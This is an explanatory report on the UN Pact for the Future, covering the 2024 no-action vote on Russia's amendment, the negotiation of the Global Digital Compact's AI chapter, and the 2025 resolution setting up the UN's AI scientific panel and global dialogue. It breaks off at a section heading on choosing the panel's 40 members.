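# The UN Pact for the Future: the 2024 vote on Russia's amendment and the AI bodies that followed

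## What the Pact is and what it says about AI

The Pact for the Future is a non-binding declaration that the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, the first day of a two-day meeting of world leaders in New York called the Summit of the Future. It consists of 56 actions and two annexes. The first annex, the Global Digital Compact, covers digital cooperation. In its chapter on artificial intelligence, governments committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The second annex is the Declaration on Future Generations. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider an amendment led by Russia, and shortly afterwards adopted all three texts together without a vote.

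### What an Assembly resolution can do

The Pact is General Assembly resolution 79/1. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, and under the UN Charter most of the resolutions it passes are recommendations, so a state that ignores the Pact breaks no treaty. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It approves the budget, gives the Secretary-General tasks and can create new bodies. The AI chapter includes commitments that depend on what each government later does at home, such as promoting human oversight of AI, and others that the Assembly can carry out itself through a further resolution, such as creating a scientific panel inside the UN.

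Adoption without a vote is quick. The Assembly's president asks whether he may take it that the Assembly decides to adopt the text, and if nobody objects, the text passes. The question takes up one line in the session's verbatim record, the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). A state that stays quiet may support the text, or may see no gain in forcing a vote it would lose. It can also dissociate itself, putting on record that it does not consider itself part of the consensus, without stopping the adoption. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations published a statement of this kind on 23 September, saying that Russia had not blocked the Pact but did not join the consensus.

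Under rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, any delegate may move to adjourn the debate on an item, which is known as a no-action motion. Besides the proposer, two delegates may speak for the motion and two against, and the Assembly then votes on it immediately. If the motion passes, the Assembly never votes on the underlying text, so no state has to go on record about its substance.

### From "Our Common Agenda" to the final draft

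The Pact grew out of the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport (2024), in *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment*, trace the idea of a summit to "Our Common Agenda", Secretary-General António Guterres's 2021 report. The Global Digital Compact comes from the same report. According to *Global Digital Compact*, a page by the internet policy observatory Digital Watch, Guterres envisioned a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" in which companies and civil society would help develop the Compact before the summit.

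Under paragraph 4 of resolution 76/307, which the Assembly adopted on 8 September 2022, the summit's outcome was to be "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". The Assembly can ordinarily pass a resolution by majority, but this clause let a state that had rejected the draft object on procedural as well as political grounds. It could claim that the Assembly was breaking its own terms by considering the draft at all. On the morning of the summit, delegates still disagreed about the words "agreed in advance", and Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, suggested that the UN's Office of Legal Affairs explain them.

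Six ambassadors ran the talks in pairs, as co-facilitators. Germany and Namibia handled the Pact, Jamaica and the Netherlands the Declaration, and Sweden and Zambia the Compact, with Zambia having replaced Rwanda. Co-facilitators hear the delegations' comments and then issue the next draft, so the text depends a good deal on their judgement of which wording delegations will accept.

They used the silence procedure to finalize a text. They sent a draft to all member states with a deadline, and it stood as agreed unless a state objected in time, which diplomats call breaking silence. After an objection, only the disputed passages reopen, according to the DNS Research Federation (2024), an internet research group. At least one state broke silence on each of the three texts.

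The Compact went first, and its third revision drew more than ten objections in July, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024). DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, listed among the objectors the United States, EU states, Australia, New Zealand, Russia, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. These governments are unlikely to have wanted the same changes. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) reports the Western complaints that the chapters on AI, data governance and follow-up would create new institutions and processes, and that the draft did too little for the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting that includes companies and civil society as well as governments. The reasons of Russia and the Group of 77 are harder to establish. The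 signatories of ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) protested that the third revision, unlike earlier ones, was not public, and the DNS Research Federation complained that outsiders could not tell which passages were in dispute.

In August several delegations objected to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration, according to *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024), a report by the Canadian policy institute IISD. Negotiations on the Pact itself took longest. On 27 August the co-facilitators sent out a third revision, with 60 actions. Their letter (United Nations, 2024) gave states until 3 September to object, and some did. Yang (2024), the Assembly's new president, circulated the next version on 13 September with a three-day deadline, and a fifth revision followed.

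That attempt also failed on 19 September, three days before the summit, when Pakistan broke silence for the Like-Minded Group, sixteen states including China, Egypt, Iran and Russia. Global Policy UN Watch's *Special Edition* (2024) lists three paragraphs the group opposed, on restructuring government debt, on development and climate finance, and on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer states owe more. Many developed countries wanted to confine that principle to climate policy, but the adopted text includes it in the action on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, citing the Rio Declaration of 1992.

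Russia's own objections went well beyond it. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wrote to the lead negotiators the same day that the texts "still contain elements that are unacceptable". Devex's *UNGA 79 special edition*, a newsletter for people who work in development aid, quotes the letter and reports that more than 25 provisions in the draft Pact were contested. By Devex's account, these included passages urging states to respect international law and refrain from force and aggression, and calls for restraint on nuclear weapons and on the use of AI in conflict. Russia also joined Belarus, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela in opposing language on human rights, gender equality and partnerships with civil society.

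The figure of 25 therefore depends on Devex's account of the letter. Russia's public list at the summit was much shorter. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin singled out disarmament, the role of non-governmental organisations at the UN, and the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, but did not mention AI.

Vershinin also told the Assembly that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations" on the Pact, and that delegations had never sat at one table and gone through it by section and paragraph. That is an overstatement, at least for the Compact, since IISD (2024) reported a first reading with member states on 2 and 3 May and a section-by-section reading planned for 6 and 7 June. DENIC also criticised the drafting, writing that the office of the UN's technology envoy had drafted the Compact on behalf of Sweden and Zambia, that the drafts were never formally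 negotiated, and that outside groups got two-minute speaking slots which governments largely ignored. Russia did get some of what it wanted from the drafting of the Pact. Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* recounts that early drafts tied climate change to peace and security, and that the link disappeared after objections from Russia and other large emerging economies.

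On 20 September Yang (2024) circulated the final text. He wrote that it had "the broadest support of Member States" and urged all of them to join the consensus, knowing that some had not.

### The Pact outside the AI chapter

Most of the Pact concerns subjects other than AI. Its five chapters cover sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and the reform of global institutions. Some actions restate old promises, such as the target for rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Under others, a group of experts is to propose measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product, and the Secretary-General is to consider how the UN should respond to shocks that hit many countries at once. Heads of state and government are to review the whole Pact at the start of the Assembly's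 83rd session, in September 2028.

### The AI chapter of the Compact

The chapter on AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives and occupies paragraphs 50 to 63 of the annex to the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024). It does not cover military AI, because governments limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". That phrase was not yet in the matching paragraph of the June draft, the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI earlier in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on capacity-building. The Compact went further by committing governments to build institutions.

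In paragraph 56(a), governments commit to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with members from several disciplines and a balance between regions. The panel is meant to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks and initiatives. In paragraph 56(b), they commit to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will involve governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and take place on the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings.

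The remaining commitments are weaker. Governments call on standards organisations to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. They encourage partnerships to help developing countries with training, computing power, data sets and access to open models, and intend to use existing UN mechanisms for this. No state promises a specific sum, but governments ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and submit them to the Assembly by the end of its 79th session, in September 2025.

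Several of these ideas also appear in the work of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), argues for UN involvement mainly on grounds of representation. The members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. Paragraph 50 of the Compact reflects the same concern, calling for the "full and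 equal representation of all countries" in AI governance.

The first full draft of the Compact, the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, already had a panel, a dialogue and a fund, so the negotiators were not simply striking items from the Advisory Body's final list. The body had published an interim report in December 2023. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) records that the final report came out on 19 September 2024, which was also the day silence broke for the last time. The co-facilitators' first proposal, the experts' final recommendations and the text the Assembly adopted can therefore be compared as three separate versions.

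| | Zero draft, April 2024 | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Reports every six months; early warning where necessary; help with common definitions and assessment methods | Annual report; quarterly digests on AI and development; ad hoc reports on new risks | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity; no timetable |
| Dialogue | Annual; experts from AI safety institutes among the participants | Twice a year; voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents; discussion of the Panel's reports | On the margins of existing meetings; no timetable |
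| Standards | Call for standard-setters to harmonise AI standards | Permanent exchange with a register of definitions and standards | Call for standards organisations to collaborate |
| Money | Global fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Global fund for AI | Voluntary financing options, for the Secretary-General to propose |
| UN staff | Office for digital and emerging technology | AI office close to the Secretary-General | Proposal for a digital coordination office, for the Assembly to consider |

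The adopted text kept both institutions but dropped most of their specifications. According to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, the Dialogue was an "International Contact Group on AI Governance" in the first revision, in May, and would meet every year. By July it was a dialogue again, and the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) said it "could be informed by" the Panel's work. The adopted text omits that clause. The Advisory Body had wanted this connection and compared it to the one between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments, and the yearly UN climate conferences. Without it, nothing in paragraph 56 obliges anyone in the Dialogue to take up the Panel's findings.

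By contrast, the wording on the fund became stronger at the end. In the July draft, governments only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options. In September they requested that he do so and asked him to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendation of a Global Fund on AI. This is the only proposal that the AI chapter credits to the Advisory Body by name. Governments also added the word "voluntary". The Compact contains no equivalent of the standards exchange. Instead of creating an AI office, governments requested a proposal for a general digital office, built on the existing technology envoy's office.

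Smaller edits also weakened the text. Under the April draft, governments would have committed to "adhere to" the recommendation on AI ethics of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and recognised a "central role" for the UN in supporting international AI governance. In the adopted text, they take the recommendation "into account" and call the role "important". Given the Western objections in July to new institutions, negotiators appear to have trimmed the Panel and the Dialogue in order to keep them, though the drafts do not show which government asked for which cut.

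The Compact leaves nearly all the practical details open. It does not specify how many experts sit on the Panel, who picks them, how often they report or who pays, nor how often the Dialogue meets or what form any result should take. Under paragraph 57, two new co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, were to work out these details in terms of reference for the Assembly to adopt. On the morning of the summit, a Secretariat official told delegates that a handful of requests elsewhere in the Pact would cost $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025. He had no figure for the Panel and the Dialogue "in the absence of modalities", the UN's word for the rules by which a body works.

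## The vote of 22 September 2024 and the reactions to it

Delegates arrived on Sunday 22 September without knowing whether the Assembly would adopt the Pact. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, an Associated Press report. Diplomats had reportedly expected Russia to accept the compromise despite its threats, according to DW's *UN reform plan adopted despite Russian opposition* (2024). Yang opened the meeting at 9.25 a.m., urged every state to support the text and gave the floor to Vershinin to introduce an amendment.

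### The amendment and Russia's case

The amendment would have added one paragraph after paragraph 17 of the Pact. The United Nations' *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), dated 20 September, names six sponsors: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. In the new paragraph, member states would have reaffirmed that an "intergovernmental decision-making process" drives the UN and, citing Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, that the UN shall not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". They would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN, its funds and its programmes respect that rule, and where they duplicate work, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact". He would have had to bring proposals for avoiding duplication to the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2025.

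Most of this repeated what the Charter already provides, but the sponsors left out the Charter's exemption for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, such as Security Council sanctions. The amendment would not have deleted a word of the Pact, though the Associated Press wrote in the ABC News report that it would have "significantly watered down the pact". The danger to the Pact lay in how governments might have used the evaluation, which was new. A state that regards criticism of its human rights record as interference could have cited the evaluation against the UN's human rights office, which was one of Russia's stated grievances.

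Before introducing the amendment, Vershinin asked the Assembly to postpone the decision. According to the United Nations verbatim record, he argued that "we have nothing to adopt today" because states had never agreed on the text in advance by consensus. He said the coordinators had included provisions dictated mainly by Western countries and had refused every Russian request to negotiate the disputed points. He wanted talks to continue until the document suited everyone "without exception". That standard closely follows the consensus clause, but it would have let any one of 193 governments delay the Pact indefinitely.

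He said Russia would put forward its amendment only if the Assembly insisted on going ahead. He presented the amendment as a way to save money during the UN's budget crisis and to protect the global South from Western states that had not kept their earlier promises on development.

### The no-action motion and the adoption

The representative of the Republic of the Congo, which chaired the African Group, spoke next on the group's behalf, raising a point of order. He said that the world was at a crossroads, that states needed to show unity, and that the amendment would not help Africa achieve its "legitimate hopes and aspirations". He did not discuss non-interference or duplication. He proposed that the Assembly take no decision on the amendment. Yang treated this as a motion under rule 74 and read the rule aloud.

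Mexico and Cameroon took the two speaking slots in favour of the motion. Mexico said that it too would have liked to propose amendments on its own priorities, but that the draft was the best result possible. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" that displayed the arrogance of certain Western states, although the African Group had proposed it. Venezuela also objected, with more reason, that the motion kept governments from giving their views on the substance of the amendment. Belarus spoke last and asked the Assembly, in one sentence, to consider that substance. The motion then passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

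After a Secretariat official read a statement on costs, Yang reminded delegates that they were to explain their positions in their national speeches or in a debate on 7 October, not in the opening segment. He asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact, and nobody objected. Russia had just said there was nothing to adopt, but it did not ask for a vote, which it would almost certainly have lost.

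The only vote that morning was therefore on whether to take up the amendment, and much of the press coverage got this wrong. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), from IISD's conference reporting service, reported that 143 countries voted against the amendment itself. The Associated Press wrote that Yang "put the pact to a vote". *Entre el aislamiento internacional y un horizonte sostenible*, an article in the Argentine daily La Nación, described the Pact as backed by more than 140 countries, treating a procedural vote as a measure of support for the text. DW attributed the motion to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which voted for it but did not propose it.

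### Disputed claims about the procedure

Mexico told the Assembly that the text of the amendment "was never raised during negotiations". Venezuela answered that its substance had come up and that nobody had taken it into account. Both can be right, because delegations may have discussed the substance without negotiating over that exact paragraph. They can hardly have negotiated over the paragraph itself, since the sponsors' document has the same date as Yang's letter circulating the final Pact.

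The United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records that on 7 October Pakistan, speaking for the Like-Minded Group, regretted that the Pact "could not mention certain core principles", including non-interference and sovereign equality. This suggests that members had asked for them to be included. But Pakistan was speaking after the vote, for a group that includes Russia, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, and none of the three paragraphs the group opposed when it broke silence on 19 September concerned non-interference. Venezuela did not say whether anyone had earlier proposed the Secretary-General's evaluation.

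Russia has the better argument on the consensus clause, at least on its wording. Sixteen states had formally objected three days before the summit. In his letter of 20 September, Yang reported an "overwhelming message" of support from his meetings with delegations, but he did not claim consensus. Neville Gertze of Namibia, one of the Pact's two co-facilitators, conceded on 7 October that "consensus was not fully reached on some highly sensitive issues".

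The United Kingdom and South Africa nevertheless described the Pact as adopted by consensus. That description is fair in UN usage, but it does not mean that states had agreed beforehand.

The consequences of the breach are less clear. The clause came from one of the Assembly's own resolutions, which a later Assembly decision can override, and 143 states had just shown that they wanted to proceed. The verbatim record contains no answer to Venezuela's suggestion that the Office of Legal Affairs explain the clause. In October, Venezuela called the adoption a "flagrant violation" but asked only that it not become a precedent. Pakistan, whose group had wanted line-by-line talks, asked that the drafting method not become a precedent either. China and Egypt supported that statement, so Russia's complaint about method had wider support than its amendment did.

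### Reading the tally

All six sponsors belong to the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations, a bloc that campaigns against Western sanctions. The group's *Political Declaration Adopted at the Sixth Ministerial Meeting* lists its members at the time. The following counts sort the roll call by bloc. They leave out the State of Palestine, which belongs to the group but has no vote in the Assembly.

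| | For the motion | Against | Abstained | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members (193) | 143 | 7 | 15 | 28 |
| African Group (54) | 42 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Like-Minded Group (16) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Group of Friends (17) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Sudan was the only country besides the sponsors to vote for the amendment. Even in the two blocs closest to Russia, most governments did not vote with it. Shortly before the summit, the Like-Minded Group had secured wording that extended "common but differentiated responsibilities" to the whole of sustainable development, for which Pakistan thanked Yang on 7 October. That wording gave the group's members a reason not to put the Pact at risk, whatever they thought of its other omissions.

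Seven members of the group abstained: China, Algeria, Bolivia, Cuba, Iraq, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The other eight abstentions came from Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, the Maldives, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. China did not explain its abstention in either debate. Abstaining fits its position, since it shared Russia's objections on non-interference and drafting but did not want the Pact to fail.

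Venezuela spoke against the motion but is missing from the tally because it owed the UN too much money. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly, but can still speak, once its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years. Guterres (2024), in *رسالة مؤرخة 4 أيلول/سبتمبر 2024 موجهة من الأمين العام*, a letter to the Assembly's president, listed Afghanistan, Sao Tome and Principe, Somalia and Venezuela as the four states in this position. Venezuela needed to pay about $107.8 million to get its vote back. It had still not paid when Guterres (2025), in *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General*, put the sum at $115.7 million. In an earlier dispute over its dues, Venezuela said US sanctions had blocked its payments, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuela accuses US of blocking ability to pay UN dues*.

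The Assembly can waive the rule for a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. It did so for Sao Tome and Principe and Somalia in the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), but only on 9 October, more than two weeks after the vote on the amendment.

Arrears do not explain why the other 24 states have no recorded vote. These include Argentina, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Viet Nam. None of the five former Soviet republics of Central Asia backed the motion. Kazakhstan abstained, and the roll call has no entry for Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan or Uzbekistan. Some of the governments without a recorded vote may have wanted to avoid choosing, while others may not have had delegates in their seats. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Kyrgyzstan, Serbia and Viet Nam spoke at the summit that day, so their delegations were at least in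 New York.

### Russia's standing in Africa

Congo spoke for all 54 African nations, but only 42 of them voted for its motion. Sudan voted against it, Algeria abstained, and ten have no recorded vote: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Mali, Niger, Sao Tome and Principe, and Somalia. The Associated Press nevertheless reported that Africa's 54 nations opposed Russia.

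The agency wrote in the ABC News report that some diplomats and observers saw the outcome as "a blow to Moscow" because Russia had made inroads in countries such as Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and the Central African Republic. All four are among the ten. The outcome was a setback for Russia, because Vershinin had presented the amendment as a defence of the global South and the largest regional group in the global South moved to block it. But the vote is poor evidence that Russia had lost its closest African partners, since none of the four voted against Russia.

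States could support the motion without rejecting the amendment's content. Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe voted for the motion and two weeks later joined the Like-Minded Group's statement regretting that the Pact omitted non-interference. They could want the principle in the text and still prefer an adopted Pact without it. Russia continued to seek African governments' support. In the same debate, its delegate, Chumakov, spent several minutes on African industry and invited African governments to a ministerial conference in Sochi in November.

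### Dissent from Russia and Argentina

Vershinin had said that Russia would dissociate itself from the Pact and the Compact if the amendment failed. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported the dissociation the same day in *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for Future, despite Russia's objection*. According to DW, Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, called the Pact "unbalanced" and "a huge blow to the organization as a whole".

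By 7 October Russia's criticism was more selective. Chumakov endorsed the whole Declaration on Future Generations and offered to work on financial reform, access to technology and the digital divide. He still rejected faster nuclear disarmament, wording that he thought would prejudge a debate on more money for the human rights office, and what he described as an attempt to give non-governmental organisations equal standing with states in decisions on technology. He also claimed that many delegations shared Russia's concerns but "do not dare to say anything about it", although at least fifteen other governments had just openly expressed concerns about non-interference and drafting.

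Argentina went further than Russia, for different reasons. Its foreign minister, Diana Mondino, told the Assembly on 22 September that many points in the Pact and its annexes raised "reservations and objections". *Gran noticia para el agro*, from the Argentine farming news site Bichos de Campo, quotes the speech and welcomes Argentina's decision as great news for agriculture. In a message reproduced in a paper from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024), Mondino wrote that the country wanted "wings" for its development, free of the undue weight of decisions foreign to its goals. President Javier Milei publicly repeated the dissent on 24 September. According to El Cronista's *Milei debuta hoy en la ONU*, Mondino and Milei both saw the multilateral agenda as part of an authoritarian plan that would bring more regulation.

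Argentina's formal statement on 7 October was milder. Its delegate said that Argentina "regrettably" dissociated itself from the Pact and its annexes, citing private property and freedom of expression, religion and trade, but would keep working on "a better multilateral agenda". Argentina thus rejected all three texts, while Russia rejected only two. The dissociation had no legal effect. *Pact for the future* (2024), by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, reports that the UN confirmed that all member states, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact. Experts consulted by Chequeado thought the decision could still affect Argentina's part in global debates on development and security.

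### The debate of 7 October and other verdicts

In the October debate, several states that had accepted the Pact as a whole rejected parts of it. Hungary dissociated itself from passages on migration, Türkiye from references to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which it is not a party, and Syria from new tasks for the human rights office. Iran listed ten provisions of the Compact that it could not accept. No state that rejected specific paragraphs in the debate named one from the AI chapter.

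Austria joined the consensus "in the spirit of solidarity" despite objecting to parts of the text. Its delegate said that a paragraph on migration in the Declaration conflicted with national policy. The delegate also regretted the "significant weakening" of the disarmament language and insisted that it did not count as agreed language for future negotiations. Guterres had praised the same passages at the summit as the first agreed multilateral support for nuclear disarmament in more than a decade.

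Governments also disagreed about what they had adopted. China told the Assembly that the Pact reaffirms common but differentiated responsibilities "across all areas of development". The European Union, speaking for its members, said the principle appears only "in the strict context of climate action". China's reading is closer to the text, but the two sides never had to settle the point because the Pact was adopted without a vote.

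Some of the sharpest criticism from outside the diplomatic ranks came from Niria Alicia Garcia, a youth representative from the United States who spoke just after the adoption. According to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, she said the Pact uses terms such as "sustainable development" nearly 300 times but never mentions Indigenous Peoples' rights, which she called "green colonialism". Her claim about Indigenous rights cannot be true of the whole package, because Australia later praised the Declaration for its emphasis on the knowledge and rights of First Nations peoples. Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned that the Pact must not become "another futile exercise" and regretted that it did not recognise what developed countries should do to narrow the gap with poorer ones.

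Guterres described the Compact as "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of artificial intelligence". Every member state let it pass, but two dissociated themselves from it, and those that welcomed it wanted different things. China wanted the UN to lead on AI and develop universally recognised rules and standards. It warned against leaving governance to "a small circle or small block". Cuba asked for concrete proposals on a global AI fund without delay, while the EU called such a fund "only one potential option". The EU also wanted human rights and the participation of non-governmental groups built into the Panel and the Dialogue.

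The Western states sided against Russia in the vote but shared some of its concern about duplication. The EU urged caution about repeating work under way in Geneva and at the Internet Governance Forum. Switzerland insisted that the Panel and the Dialogue build on existing UN processes, and the United Kingdom wanted UN bodies to complement AI work elsewhere. The United States said it was proud to have supported the Compact but also warned against duplication in AI. It added that nothing in the text mandated a new UN office for AI, an idea it did not support. It later voted against appointing the Panel's members.

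## How the AI panel and dialogue were set up, 2025 to 2026

At the summit, the Secretariat had no cost estimate for the Panel and the Dialogue, and governments discussed money for the Compact before they settled how either body would work. In December 2024 Guterres asked for about $8.5 million to carry out the Pact in 2025, including $3.3 million for the Compact. Most of the Compact's share was for the new digital office, now named the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which vets such requests, questioned many of the proposed posts in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* (2024), the Advisory Committee advised against all ten new posts for the office but supported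 moving six existing donor-funded positions onto the regular budget.

### Competing designs

Talks on the terms of reference began in January 2025, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. In February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for the Panel to be structured like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and groups of independent scientists working below them. The bloc also wanted the Panel to commission studies where research was lacking, particularly on developing countries.

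For the Dialogue, it proposed one track for governments and another for companies, academics and civil society, leading to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. In March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the experts. It also opposed building the Dialogue out of existing meetings or moving it to a new city each year, which it said could make participation harder for developing countries.

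Developed countries wanted governments to have less influence over the Panel than developing countries did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says his side sought a "tenuous link" for administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while the global North opposed any channel for government influence. In their statements from early 2025, however, the developing countries had proposed a much stronger link, with an elected bureau and a plenary of governments above the scientists.

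The co-facilitators changed how panel members would be selected twice before settling on a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, summarised the first two drafts of the resolution in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

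| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | What comes out of the Dialogue, besides a summary by its Co-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints a 20-member expert committee; Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee | Nothing further |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts; governments elect half the committee and the Secretary-General appoints half | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt, when the Dialogue meets in New York |
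| Second revision, 4 June | Assembly appoints 40 from the Secretary-General's list; he considers nominations from states and others | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | Assembly appoints from his list; at most two experts per nationality | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Assembly appoints from his list; at most two per affiliation; no mention of state nominations | A declaration negotiated by governments |
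| Adopted text, 26 August | Assembly appoints from his list; at most two per nationality or affiliation; "due consideration" to state nominations | "Common understandings" reached in consultations between governments |

The first revision came closest to what the Group of 77 had asked for. It included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, give input to the Panel and elect half the appointment committee. The second revision dropped both the plenary and the committee. The Group of 77 and China said they could not support it, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025).

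Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, objected to the second revision for the opposite reason. It wanted the appointment committee back and warned against a "purely state-led" selection. That phrase overstates the change, because the Secretary-General would now draw up the list, whereas under the earlier plan governments would have elected half of the committee. But the Assembly would make the final decision, and the draft gave outside groups a smaller role in the Dialogue.

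Governments tightened the rules on conflicts of interest during June. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The third revision required disclosure and barred UN employees from the Panel.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two co-facilitators, circulated what they called the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Between the UN General Assembly's July draft and the adopted text, governments restored the reference to state nominations and replaced the negotiated declaration with something looser. The first change suited the Group of 77, which had pressed for a part in nominations. The second fell short of the "clear outcome" that the Group of 77 (2025) said it had sought, though the drafts do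 not show who asked for that change.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created a Panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The experts elect up to three Vice-Chairs and two Co-Chairs, and developed and developing countries each supply one of the Co-Chairs.

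The Panel must issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. It synthesises existing research, so its mandate does not include the commissioned studies that the Group of 77 wanted. The Co-Chairs brief the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year, but governments do not approve the report. The Panel presents the report at the Dialogue, which restores a link that negotiators had cut from the Compact.

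Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify who assesses the disclosures or which interests would disqualify an expert.

The Dialogue is held once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN meetings. The Group of 77 did not get what it wanted on either the rotation or the link to other meetings. The first session was set for Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The second was planned for New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The plenary includes a segment for ministers and other senior officials and is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. Subjects include safe systems,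 human rights, open-source models and developing countries' access to computing power.

For each session, the President of the Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments on the "common understandings", which feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue.

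Like the Compact, the two bodies deal only with non-military AI. Global Partners Digital had warned that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The resolution has no rule for such systems.

Neither body received its own budget. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, including for travel from developing countries. Donations must be public. The Group of 77 had asked for transparent funding in March. Disclosure matters more when a body that assesses AI may take money from companies that sell it.

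The two main blocs praised different parts of the result. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed capacity-building and said the Group's flexibility in the talks did not mean it had given up its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and non-governmental groups' participation in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

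### Choosing the 40 members

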